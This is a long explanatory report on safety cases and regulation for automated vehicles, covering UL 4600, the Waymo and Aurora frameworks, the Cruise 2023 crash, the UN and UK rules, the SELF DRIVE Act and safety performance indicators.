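The company therefore runs 120 tests on an unlit track, with a dummy in dark clothing lying at various angles to the lane. The car detects the dummy every time, but in the worst case from only 24 metres, which is too close to stop from 35 mph. The company then caps its cars at 25 mph at night, which cuts the stopping distance on a wet street to 21.5 metres.

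With the cap, the car could have stopped in all 120 tests, so the chance of a late detection is below 2.5% by the zero-event bound. If the car encounters a person lying in the road once every 2 million miles, such encounters would cause less than one injury crash per 80 million miles. Adding this to the earlier figure gives a total of one injury crash per 10.9 million miles, which is still within the limit. The result depends on the encounter rate, which is a guess, and on the dummy resembling a real person, so the company should record both as assumptions.

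*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes between undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, and rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite. The gap in the recordings undercut the company's claim, and the track results then rebutted it for cars at 35 mph. The company could have shown that the doubt was unfounded, changed the system or accepted some remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same options for a claim about detecting cyberattacks and treats a small remaining doubt about that claim as acceptable.

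Here the company changed the system, which increased another risk. A car doing 25 mph on a 35 mph street is more likely to be hit from behind, so the branch on rear-end collisions needs new evidence. The team responsible for that branch could miss this, because a tree diagram doesn't flag such effects.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, the main standard for safety cases of this kind, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026. It added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

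The standard requires a developer to write a safety case that supports its claims with evidence, and to have someone independent assess it. The standard covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance, and people who interact with the vehicle without driving it, such as passengers and mechanics. It also covers foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors. It leaves most cybersecurity details to other standards but requires a security plan.

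Its most distinctive feature is its long lists of prompts, which are topics and pitfalls the safety case should address. Some prompts are compulsory. A developer can set others aside, but has to record why for many of them. In the pedestrian example, a prompt about maintenance could lead the company to ask what happens if a mechanic knocks a camera slightly out of line. The car might then detect people later at night, even though every software test was sound. The company would have to add a claim that mechanics check the cameras after repairs, and evidence that they do.

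The prompts draw on what has gone wrong before, so they work best against hazards that the industry knows about but a particular team has forgotten. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Design teams are expected to add items that suit their own vehicles and ODDs. A guest on a podcast from the Center for Auto Safety therefore overstated the standard's coverage when he or she said that it prompts companies for "everything they need to consider".

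UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for driving on the road, such as a required number of test miles, a maximum crash rate or an acceptable level of risk. Koopman, who led the drafting, told Underwriters Laboratories that the approach gives the flexibility to ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". A single figure would also fit badly because a truck on a Texas freeway and a robotaxi in San Francisco face different dangers. In addition, there was no agreed figure to adopt.

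The developer therefore chooses its own risk limit and has to justify it. An assessor can object that one injury crash per 5 million miles is too many, but can't point to a number in UL 4600 that the developer has failed to meet. This makes the standard much more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has described its method in more detail than its results. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes the absence of unreasonable risk as the top goal and applies it to the whole service, including remote assistance and roadside help.

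For each method of evaluating the system, Waymo states an acceptance criterion, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. For its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo has to defend its model of an attentive driver as a fair comparison, and separately show that the tests properly measure the car's performance against that model. Separating the two claims is useful because a system can genuinely pass a test that was badly chosen.

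Waymo writes its argument in tables because it considers them easier than diagrams for its staff to use and maintain. Each table has columns for the context, the argument, a link to the evidence, limitations and counter-arguments.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. Several concern driving, including the predicted collision rate compared with human drivers, compliance with traffic rules, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't or become stranded. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and resolved serious issues on time. The criterion for rare, severe situations can include the rate at which engineers discover new ones. This rate is close to the Good-Turing count, but Waymo hasn't published figures for it.

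At Waymo, the owner of each method reports to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release but limit the weather, the cities, the number of miles or the speed of the rollout. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement because it thinks nobody can yet add up such different risks in one calculation.

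This accurately reflects the state of the art, but it leaves the decision hard to check from outside. The criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists relies on a qualitative analysis against context-dependent targets, which the paper doesn't give. Readers therefore can't do the same arithmetic for Waymo as for the invented company's branch. Waymo argues that industry and regulators should agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that companies don't agree on how to build the case for launching.

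### Aurora's published claims

Aurora has published the top four levels of its safety case framework, in a version dated January 2023. The main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, it stays safe after faults, it copes with misuse and unavoidable events, the company resolves safety problems, and the company is trustworthy.

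Aurora says its full safety case framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. The company selects the relevant claims for each vehicle and use. For example, a truck with a supervisor aboard needs claims about hiring and training that person, while a driverless truck needs other claims instead. Aurora completed a driverless safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston before it launched there in April 2025. *Guiding the Industry* (2025), by Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, reports that the company has since done the same for several releases.

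Aurora calls a claim closed once the requirement behind it has passed its tests and staff have filed the evidence. If the requirement fails, engineers can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the company's Safety Review Board can accept the risk. A closed safety case can therefore include failed requirements that senior managers judged tolerable. Accepting some risk is sensible in principle, since no vehicle is perfect, but nobody outside the company can see how many risks the board accepted or how serious they were.

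| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Robotaxis | Mostly heavy trucks |
| Main branches | Twelve criteria for approving a release | Five claims about the vehicle and the company |
| Format | Tables, with columns for limitations and counter-arguments | A tree of claims |
| Who approves a launch | Safety Board | Safety Review Board |
| Public | The method, the criteria, several test methods and detailed crash data | The top four levels of claims and a general safety report |
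| Outsiders can't check | The finished argument, most targets and the internal evidence | The lower claims, the evidence and the accepted risks |

Outsiders can look for missing topics in Aurora's tree and test Waymo's predictions against its crash data after the fact. But they can't use either to trace a claim to a test report, so they can't tell whether anyone considered people lying in the road. Favarò and colleagues themselves point out that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system. Readers also can't use the two safety cases to rank the companies because, as Lin and colleagues observe, a safety case argues that a single system is acceptable.

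### When an incident refutes a claim

A safety case can record the assumptions the developer is relying on, so that people can challenge them before launch and recognise when later events contradict them, even though it can't list failures that nobody has imagined.

Writing down an assumption might have exposed a weakness in Uber's test programme, which relied on operators to deal with people crossing mid-block. If Uber had written "the operator is watching the road" in a safety case, a reviewer could have cited the company's own records of operators breaking the phone rules as an obvious defeater. Uber would then have had to check the recordings more often, put a second person back in the car or explain why it did neither.

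Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a safety case should be revised. Its safety case presumably includes a claim that a car stays stopped while a bus has its red lights flashing. The violations in September 2025 refuted any such claim. Besides changing the software, the safety team has to find out which tests supported the claim and why they missed the fault, then check every other claim that relied on those tests, including any about fire engines and other priority vehicles. Until it has new evidence, the company can narrow the context, for example by keeping its cars off the road when children are getting on and off buses, as the Austin school district had asked.

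The violation in Austin the following January calls for a different revision because it followed a remote agent's wrong answer. The assumption that failed was that agents answer the car's questions correctly. A company that has written down this assumption should also have data on how often agents are wrong and a reason for letting one answer override what the car detected.

Developers can also attach a measurement to a claim, so that they notice a rising error rate before anyone is hurt. All this works only if somebody keeps the safety case up to date, because the software changes every few weeks and a case that describes last year's release doesn't show that the current one is safe.

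### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably escaped around the time of a mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. But the people preparing it generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the task as complete with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to check the work properly.

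Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence about common crashes. But engineers at a successful robotaxi company could easily take a low rate as proof that the cars are safe, which would leave them little reason to search hard for a rare fault. A safety case can also be so large that reviewers miss the one piece of evidence that matters among thousands.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who know and operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. He also criticised auditors who check how a company produced its safety case without checking whether the contents are right.

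### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early in the design. In a 2020 white paper, she also criticised GSN for its tree structure, which she said encourages this bias and treats claims as independent of one another.

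Uber's decisions support the point about independence. An engineer could have defended switching off Volvo's emergency braking in one branch of a safety case, the one-second delay in another and the reliance on operators in a third. The combination was dangerous because it left a distracted operator as the only protection in the first second of an emergency.

Waymo responds by adding two columns to its tables, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments. Listing limitations keeps authors from overselling the system with a neat argument, and listing counter-arguments forces them to consider alternatives. Safety specialists who didn't develop the methods write the case, experts from the relevant teams correct it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also includes the engineers' design work in the case, to answer the criticism that companies write safety cases only after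 finishing the design.

These safeguards are real but weaker than they may appear. The template has space for "notes of the rejection of alternatives", where rejected objections would naturally go, but no natural place for an objection that was upheld. All three groups also work for Waymo. An employee can be a tough critic, but would need unusual confidence to delay a launch that the whole company is waiting for.

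### Putting a number on confidence

A reader who faces hundreds of claims may want a single number for how far to trust the conclusion. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, usually by scoring the evidence and combining the scores up the tree of claims. In a 2017 paper, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these proposals. Most of the proposals included an example in which the method gave a sensible answer, but Graydon and Holloway changed the examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible answers.

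Two simple methods, with invented numbers, show how this happens. Suppose a case has 20 claims, 19 with 99% confidence and one, that the brakes work, with no support at all. The average is 94%, even though the car should not be used. Multiplying the scores gives zero, which avoids that mistake, but the result then depends on how the case is divided into claims. A case with 200 claims at 99% each scores 13%. Combining pairs of claims into 100 broader ones, each again scored at 99%, raises the result to 37% without any change in the car. Multiplication also treats the doubts as independent, although one faulty simulator might be the source of many of them.

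The truck developer PlusAI reported "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4% for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. PlusAI lists this among its measures of commercial readiness, so it is best read as progress towards a finished safety case, not as the probability that the trucks are safe. The remaining 6.6% could include the hardest claims.

### Assurance 2.0

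Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to answer these criticisms without giving up safety cases. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for defeaters central and requires the finished case to record those its authors have answered. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that reviewers may go further and build a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Leveson wants engineers to do something similar, but while the design is still easy to change.

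Under this method, argument steps should also be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be true. In the pedestrian example, "the car detected nearly everyone in the recordings" doesn't imply "the car will detect nearly everyone in service". The step becomes deductive only if the company adds the claim that the people in the recordings resemble those the cars will meet. Writing that claim down makes it much more likely that someone will ask whether the recordings include people lying down.

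Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for accepting a case is indefeasibility, meaning reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. They agree that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that they give no threshold for how strong evidence has to be, so each team has to set its own. Reviewers also can judge indefeasibility only from what they know at the time. In September 2025, a reviewer might reasonably have thought that nothing would overturn Waymo's claims about school buses. The method makes it more likely that someone will ask the right question, but it can't do much more for a system that can fail in many rare ways.

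### Independent reviews

Outside assessors can reduce the bias, depending on what they examine. In late 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months (Waymo, 2025). According to EVMagz, TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's safety framework complied with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance cases.

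Problems soon arose in both programmes. In December the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote agents, and in January an agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus. These events show that a programme's compliance with a standard is little evidence for a particular claim, such as how many requests the agents can handle at once. They don't show that TÜV SÜD did its work badly, since no audit can prevent every mistake. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer nevertheless cited the audit in testimony to the US Senate in February 2026, while two federal agencies were investigating the company.

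Aurora's latest review examined its safety case in more depth. Over three months in 2026, the engineering firm Edge Case assessed the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims, chosen by Edge Case, against UL 4600 and other standards. It concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with good practice and actively maintained. Edge Case's announcement didn't include the sampled claims or any weaknesses it had found.

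Checking only a sample of claims can miss poorly supported ones. If 10 claims out of 500 have poor support and an assessor picks 50 at random, the chance of picking none of those 10 is about 35%. An experienced assessor will do better by choosing the claims that matter most. The relationship between the two companies is a more awkward problem, because Aurora hired Edge Case and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports Aurora's statement that he had no part in choosing the project or influencing the findings. That may well be true, but a reviewer with no such tie would have been more convincing.

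### Whether safety cases make anything safer

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. No one has run a controlled trial in which some companies wrote safety cases and similar ones didn't, and regulators probably wouldn't allow one. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources for NASA in 2017 and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They found plausible ways in which safety cases could help, such as making engineers think more carefully, but the support came largely from experience and individual cases.

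The offshore oil industry is probably the best-known success story for safety cases. British waters haven't had another disaster on the scale of the Piper Alpha fire since safety cases became compulsory. But the inquiry into the fire made 106 recommendations, so nobody can separate the effect of safety cases from that of the other changes. Such disasters are also too rare for their absence to be strong evidence. If one would otherwise have happened every 20 years on average, which is only a guess, there would still have been an 18% chance of none in the 34 years since the 1992 rules.

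Automated driving so far adds little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Waymo has the best published safety record, but it opened its driverless service in 2020 and was still developing its formal safety case in 2023. Its earlier testing and review methods, which the safety case later organised, may explain much of that record. Aurora finished its safety case before launching without a driver, but it hasn't published enough mileage and crash data for a comparison like Waymo's.

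Companies could provide more direct evidence by publishing each change they made because of the safety case, such as the invented company's 25 mph cap, and the defeater that led to it. A long list of changes made before launch would be hard to produce from a paper exercise, though it wouldn't prove that the cars are safe.

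## Approval and monitoring after deployment

Internal boards at Waymo and Aurora decided that their companies' safety cases were good enough to justify a launch. In much of the world, a public authority also has to approve a car before anyone can sell it, but the United States leaves most of that decision to the manufacturer.

### Approval and self-certification

The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which an authority checks a manufacturer's documents and sample vehicles before the model goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA later tests some vehicles and investigates possible defects, and it can order a recall.

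For brakes or airbags, the two systems can lead to similar cars because both rely on fixed tests that anyone can repeat. No such test exists for driving in general. Federal standards must be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and none yet covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company whose car meets the existing standards can therefore add an ADS without certifying anything about its driving. NHTSA steps in only if it suspects a defect, as it did with Waymo's driving around school buses.

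Under type approval, an authority checks a driving system before it goes on the market, but the authority has to be able to judge such a system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for European authorities to approve fully automated vehicles, and the Commission amended it in March 2026.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules, adopted two instruments on automated driving with a shared technical core. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)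 describes such global regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to turn into law. A country that can't turn one into law should give WP.29 its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules.

Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185. The vote in June was enough to establish the global regulation, but that regulation changes nothing on the road until a country acts on it.

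Both instruments cover Level 3 and above, in trucks and buses as well as cars. The ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither instrument defines this standard as a crash rate or a number of test miles. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with pass marks, according to *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

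| What the manufacturer has to provide | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| A safety management system, meaning its processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risk over the vehicle's life | Internal and external auditors, at intervals |
| A safety case | The approval authority under Regulation 185, or an assessor under the global regulation |
| Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads | The authority or assessor, which can ask for more tests |
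| Reports on safety problems in service | The authority, relying largely on the manufacturer's data |

The audit examines how the company works, so passing it is only indirect evidence about the car. A company could have a sound procedure for reviewing software updates and still release a faulty one, such as the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows an assessor to choose confirmatory tests of the car based on the claims in its safety case. The tests can be inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its edge or outside it. For example, if the safety case claims that the car detects people lying in the road, the assessor can put a dummy there. Under one proposal for the guidance, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during its road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the ADS had contributed,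 the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

The number of tests needed is a matter of judgement. For tests of the car's fallback response, the European Commission proposed guidance that leaves out statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The manufacturer would instead have to justify the number it chose. This approach suits very different vehicles, but two authorities could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Mutual recognition makes this problem more serious, because a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient authority and use the approval in other countries. Each country still controls its own traffic law and can decide whether to allow driverless services.

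After launch, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them. The car also has to store data about the ADS in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. The guidance would stop trivial faults from triggering a crisis. But the manufacturer would probably do the first analysis, and Waymo's school-bus fault, which had led to 12 known citations and no collisions, could have looked both infrequent and minor.

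Officials are already working on gaps in the rules. The drafting group's list of topics that the original texts don't address includes remote assistance, which played a part in both the San Francisco power-cut stoppages and the January school-bus violation. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and a clearer path from monitoring results to a review of the approval. Japan raised the difficulty of investigating accidents when a single network does the whole driving task. Britain pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence", one of the reporting categories, is logically inconsistent. A guidance document followed on 13 November, and a new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

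China is writing its own regulation. Its delegate said in January that the regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, consult on it and put it before Parliament. The principles must serve two aims: that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them. The second aim is close to a positive risk balance.

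The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. A named company then becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives, and journeys without a responsible person aboard need a licensed operator. Ministers must monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the safety principles and publish an annual report. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes instead of assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

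The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone is killed or badly hurt as a result. A manager nominated by the company can also be prosecuted. Much of this depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

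### California's permits

California requires permits even though the federal government doesn't. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a permit at once if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public.

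Suspending a permit is a blunt measure for a moderate problem. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or the areas and weather in which it operates. The rules would also require regular reports on hard braking and stranded cars, which could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

Another California law, in force since July 2026, lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. This should help at an ordinary fire, but it would help less in a city-wide power cut, when many cars are waiting for remote staff and can't move.

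### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, and the Nissan's driver drove off. An empty driverless Cruise car in that lane braked slightly, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath it. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped with a wheel on her leg. She survived with serious injuries.

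Cruise had designed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over after others, so that they wouldn't block traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car pulled over because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The woman's legs were visible in one of the car's cameras, but the system failed to recognise that a person was there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar crash.

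Cruise met NHTSA, the DMV and other officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, reported that more than 100 employees, including senior ones, already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of the written report it sent NHTSA that day and out of the update due ten days after the crash. The account it gave journalists ended with the car's first stop, before the dragging.

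The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

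Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The total of about $2.1 million was small next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing the permits was a far heavier penalty.

The federal database had an entry for the crash almost immediately. It was recorded as an injury crash that a human driver had started, which would hardly have worried anyone watching crash rates. The main safety problem was that the car could drive off with a person underneath it, and the clearest evidence of this was in a recording that Cruise controlled. A regulator that relies on a company's summary can miss this kind of failure even if every crash is reported on time.

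Regulators could ask for the original recordings soon after every serious crash and compare the company's account with those of police and fire crews. The UN rules on stored data should make this easier, provided that the authority doesn't have to know what the data contains before collecting it. Criminal penalties like Britain's give managers a personal reason to speak up, and might have made someone in the meeting more inclined to describe the video, which was hard to see.

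### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, H.R. 7390, in the U.S. Congress on 5 February 2026. It would bar a manufacturer from selling an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one "unless the manufacturer has developed a safety case". The case would have to provide claims, arguments and evidence for the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury".

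The bill requires the case to include the ODD, the hazard analyses, the manufacturer's acceptance criteria and the backups for critical parts. The case must also explain how the vehicle meets a set of competencies, such as obeying traffic law and responding to school buses and emergency vehicles. (As introduced, the bill cites the wrong paragraph for this list, a minor drafting error.) NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a safety standard requiring a case for each version of an ADS.

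Critics object that nobody would have to verify the safety case before deployment, and the bill's text supports them. The manufacturer develops the case, draws its own conclusion and gives it to NHTSA only "upon request". NHTSA could ask for the case before a launch, but the bill does not require the agency to request, read or approve it.

Defenders can reply that American vehicle standards have always worked this way, and that checking hundreds of claims for every software release would overwhelm NHTSA. The bill would also extend existing civil penalties to companies that break the new requirements. These points are fair, but NHTSA can check compliance with an ordinary standard by buying a car and repeating the test, whereas a safety case rests on evidence inside the company. A reasonable compromise would be to require an independent review before the first driverless launch and after major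 changes, and let the company handle smaller updates itself.

The bill would improve the crash data in one respect, by requiring every manufacturer to report its automated miles each quarter. However, manufacturers would have to report only the total and the part driven in commercial service, not separate figures by city, software version or whether a human was supervising. The requirement would end after five years.

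Under the bill, crash reports would also arrive later. A company would have 30 days after a serious crash to report it, or ten days after learning of it if that is later. With that deadline, Cruise could have waited until 1 November 2023 to report, eight days after California suspended its permits. The bill would replace NHTSA's current reporting order for ADS crashes. It would also stop states from requiring their own reports of the crashes it covers, though state agencies would have access to the federal reports.

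States also couldn't ban the sale of an ADS if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. They would keep their power over traffic law, registration and insurance. Whether California could still refuse a deployment permit is less clear, and a court might have to decide.

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill's deadline for the rule setting up the crash database, 30 September 2026, has passed. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance.

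| | Who decides before launch | What happens to the safety case | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Authority reviews it | Approval authority |
| Britain | Government | Depends on further regulations | Government |
| California | DMV, and the Utilities Commission for passenger services | Part of the company's internal approval; the state decides on permits | Both agencies, through their permits |
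| SELF DRIVE Act | Manufacturer | NHTSA can request it | NHTSA, through investigations and recalls |

### Safety performance indicators

Approval is a judgement about the system as it is on one day, and the software may change within weeks. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses a set threshold, that shows the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses.

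A car in Austin committed a school-bus violation when a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. The incident suggests how a leading indicator could work. The figures here are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Remote agents wrongly clear a car to pass a loading school bus in at most one answer in 1,000 |
| Measurement | A second person reviews the recording behind each answer |
| Volume | 4,000 answers a month |
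| Threshold | Nine wrong answers in a month |

At the highest rate the claim allows, the company would expect four wrong answers a month. The Poisson model gives a 2% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of nine or more, so a fleet at the limit would have a false alarm about once in four years. If the error rate doubled to one in 500, the company would have a 41% chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance within three. Lowering the threshold to seven would raise the first-month chance to 69%, but a fleet at the limit would then have a false alarm about every nine months.

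Counting injuries instead would be far too slow. If one wrong answer in 10,000 led to an injury, even the doubled error rate would cause only about one injury a century.

After a breach, the company should stop letting agents clear cars to pass school buses and have the cars wait until the bus has finished loading. It then has to find out why the agents' answers were wrong. If their video was too blurred, their answers about dark traffic lights may also be unreliable, and the safety team has to review the claim about those too. The company can restore the old procedure once it has fixed the problem and has new evidence for the school bus claim, but it should not raise the threshold to twelve instead, because that would make the indicator useless.

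The second reviewer is essential to the example because the car's own log would not show that anything had gone wrong. It would record that the car sent a question, received an answer and followed it.

Researchers are also looking for indicators that work across companies. The European Commission tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, following distance ranked the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, and time to collision 83%. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms about single moments would still be false. The measures are probably better for comparing a fleet with its own past. Researchers would also have to show that the measures predict crashes by automated cars, which may keep different distances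 from human drivers.

### Noticing that a fleet is getting worse

A regulator with only incident counts can easily misread them. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in one quarter and 48 in the next, after it has doubled its driving and introduced a new software release:

| | Miles | Incidents | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, old release | 10 million | 20 | 2.0 |
| Second quarter, all driving | 20 million | 48 | 2.4 |
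| Second quarter, old release | 18 million | 36 | 2.0 |
| Second quarter, new release | 2 million | 12 | 6.0 |

The fleet's incident rate per mile rose by only 20%, which chance could easily explain, although the counts alone would make the fleet look more than twice as dangerous. The breakdown by software version shows that the problem is the new release, which has an incident rate three times as high. If both releases were equally safe, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of the new one having at least 12 of the 48 incidents.

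The new release may still not be the cause, since the company might have tried it first on its most difficult streets. The regulator therefore needs mileage broken down by place and time of day. It also needs incident reports that use consistent definitions, and version records that cover remote-assistance software and staffing as well as the cars.

Monitoring is of little use unless regulators can act quickly. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall, but that can take months, and Waymo's school-bus violations continued after its recall. California suspended Cruise's permits within two weeks of receiving the full video, but the order applied only in that state, and Cruise itself decided to stop operating everywhere else.

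Switching off every car at once could also be dangerous. The British government has described "remote termination", which disables an ADS until someone re-enables it, as one form of remote support that the UN rules should define. If a regulator used it on a thousand cars in traffic, the stopped cars could block the same streets that Waymo's did during the power cut. In the example above, the regulator could instead order the company to finish current trips and return the affected cars to the old release. That would remove the suspect software from the road and leave 90% of the service running.
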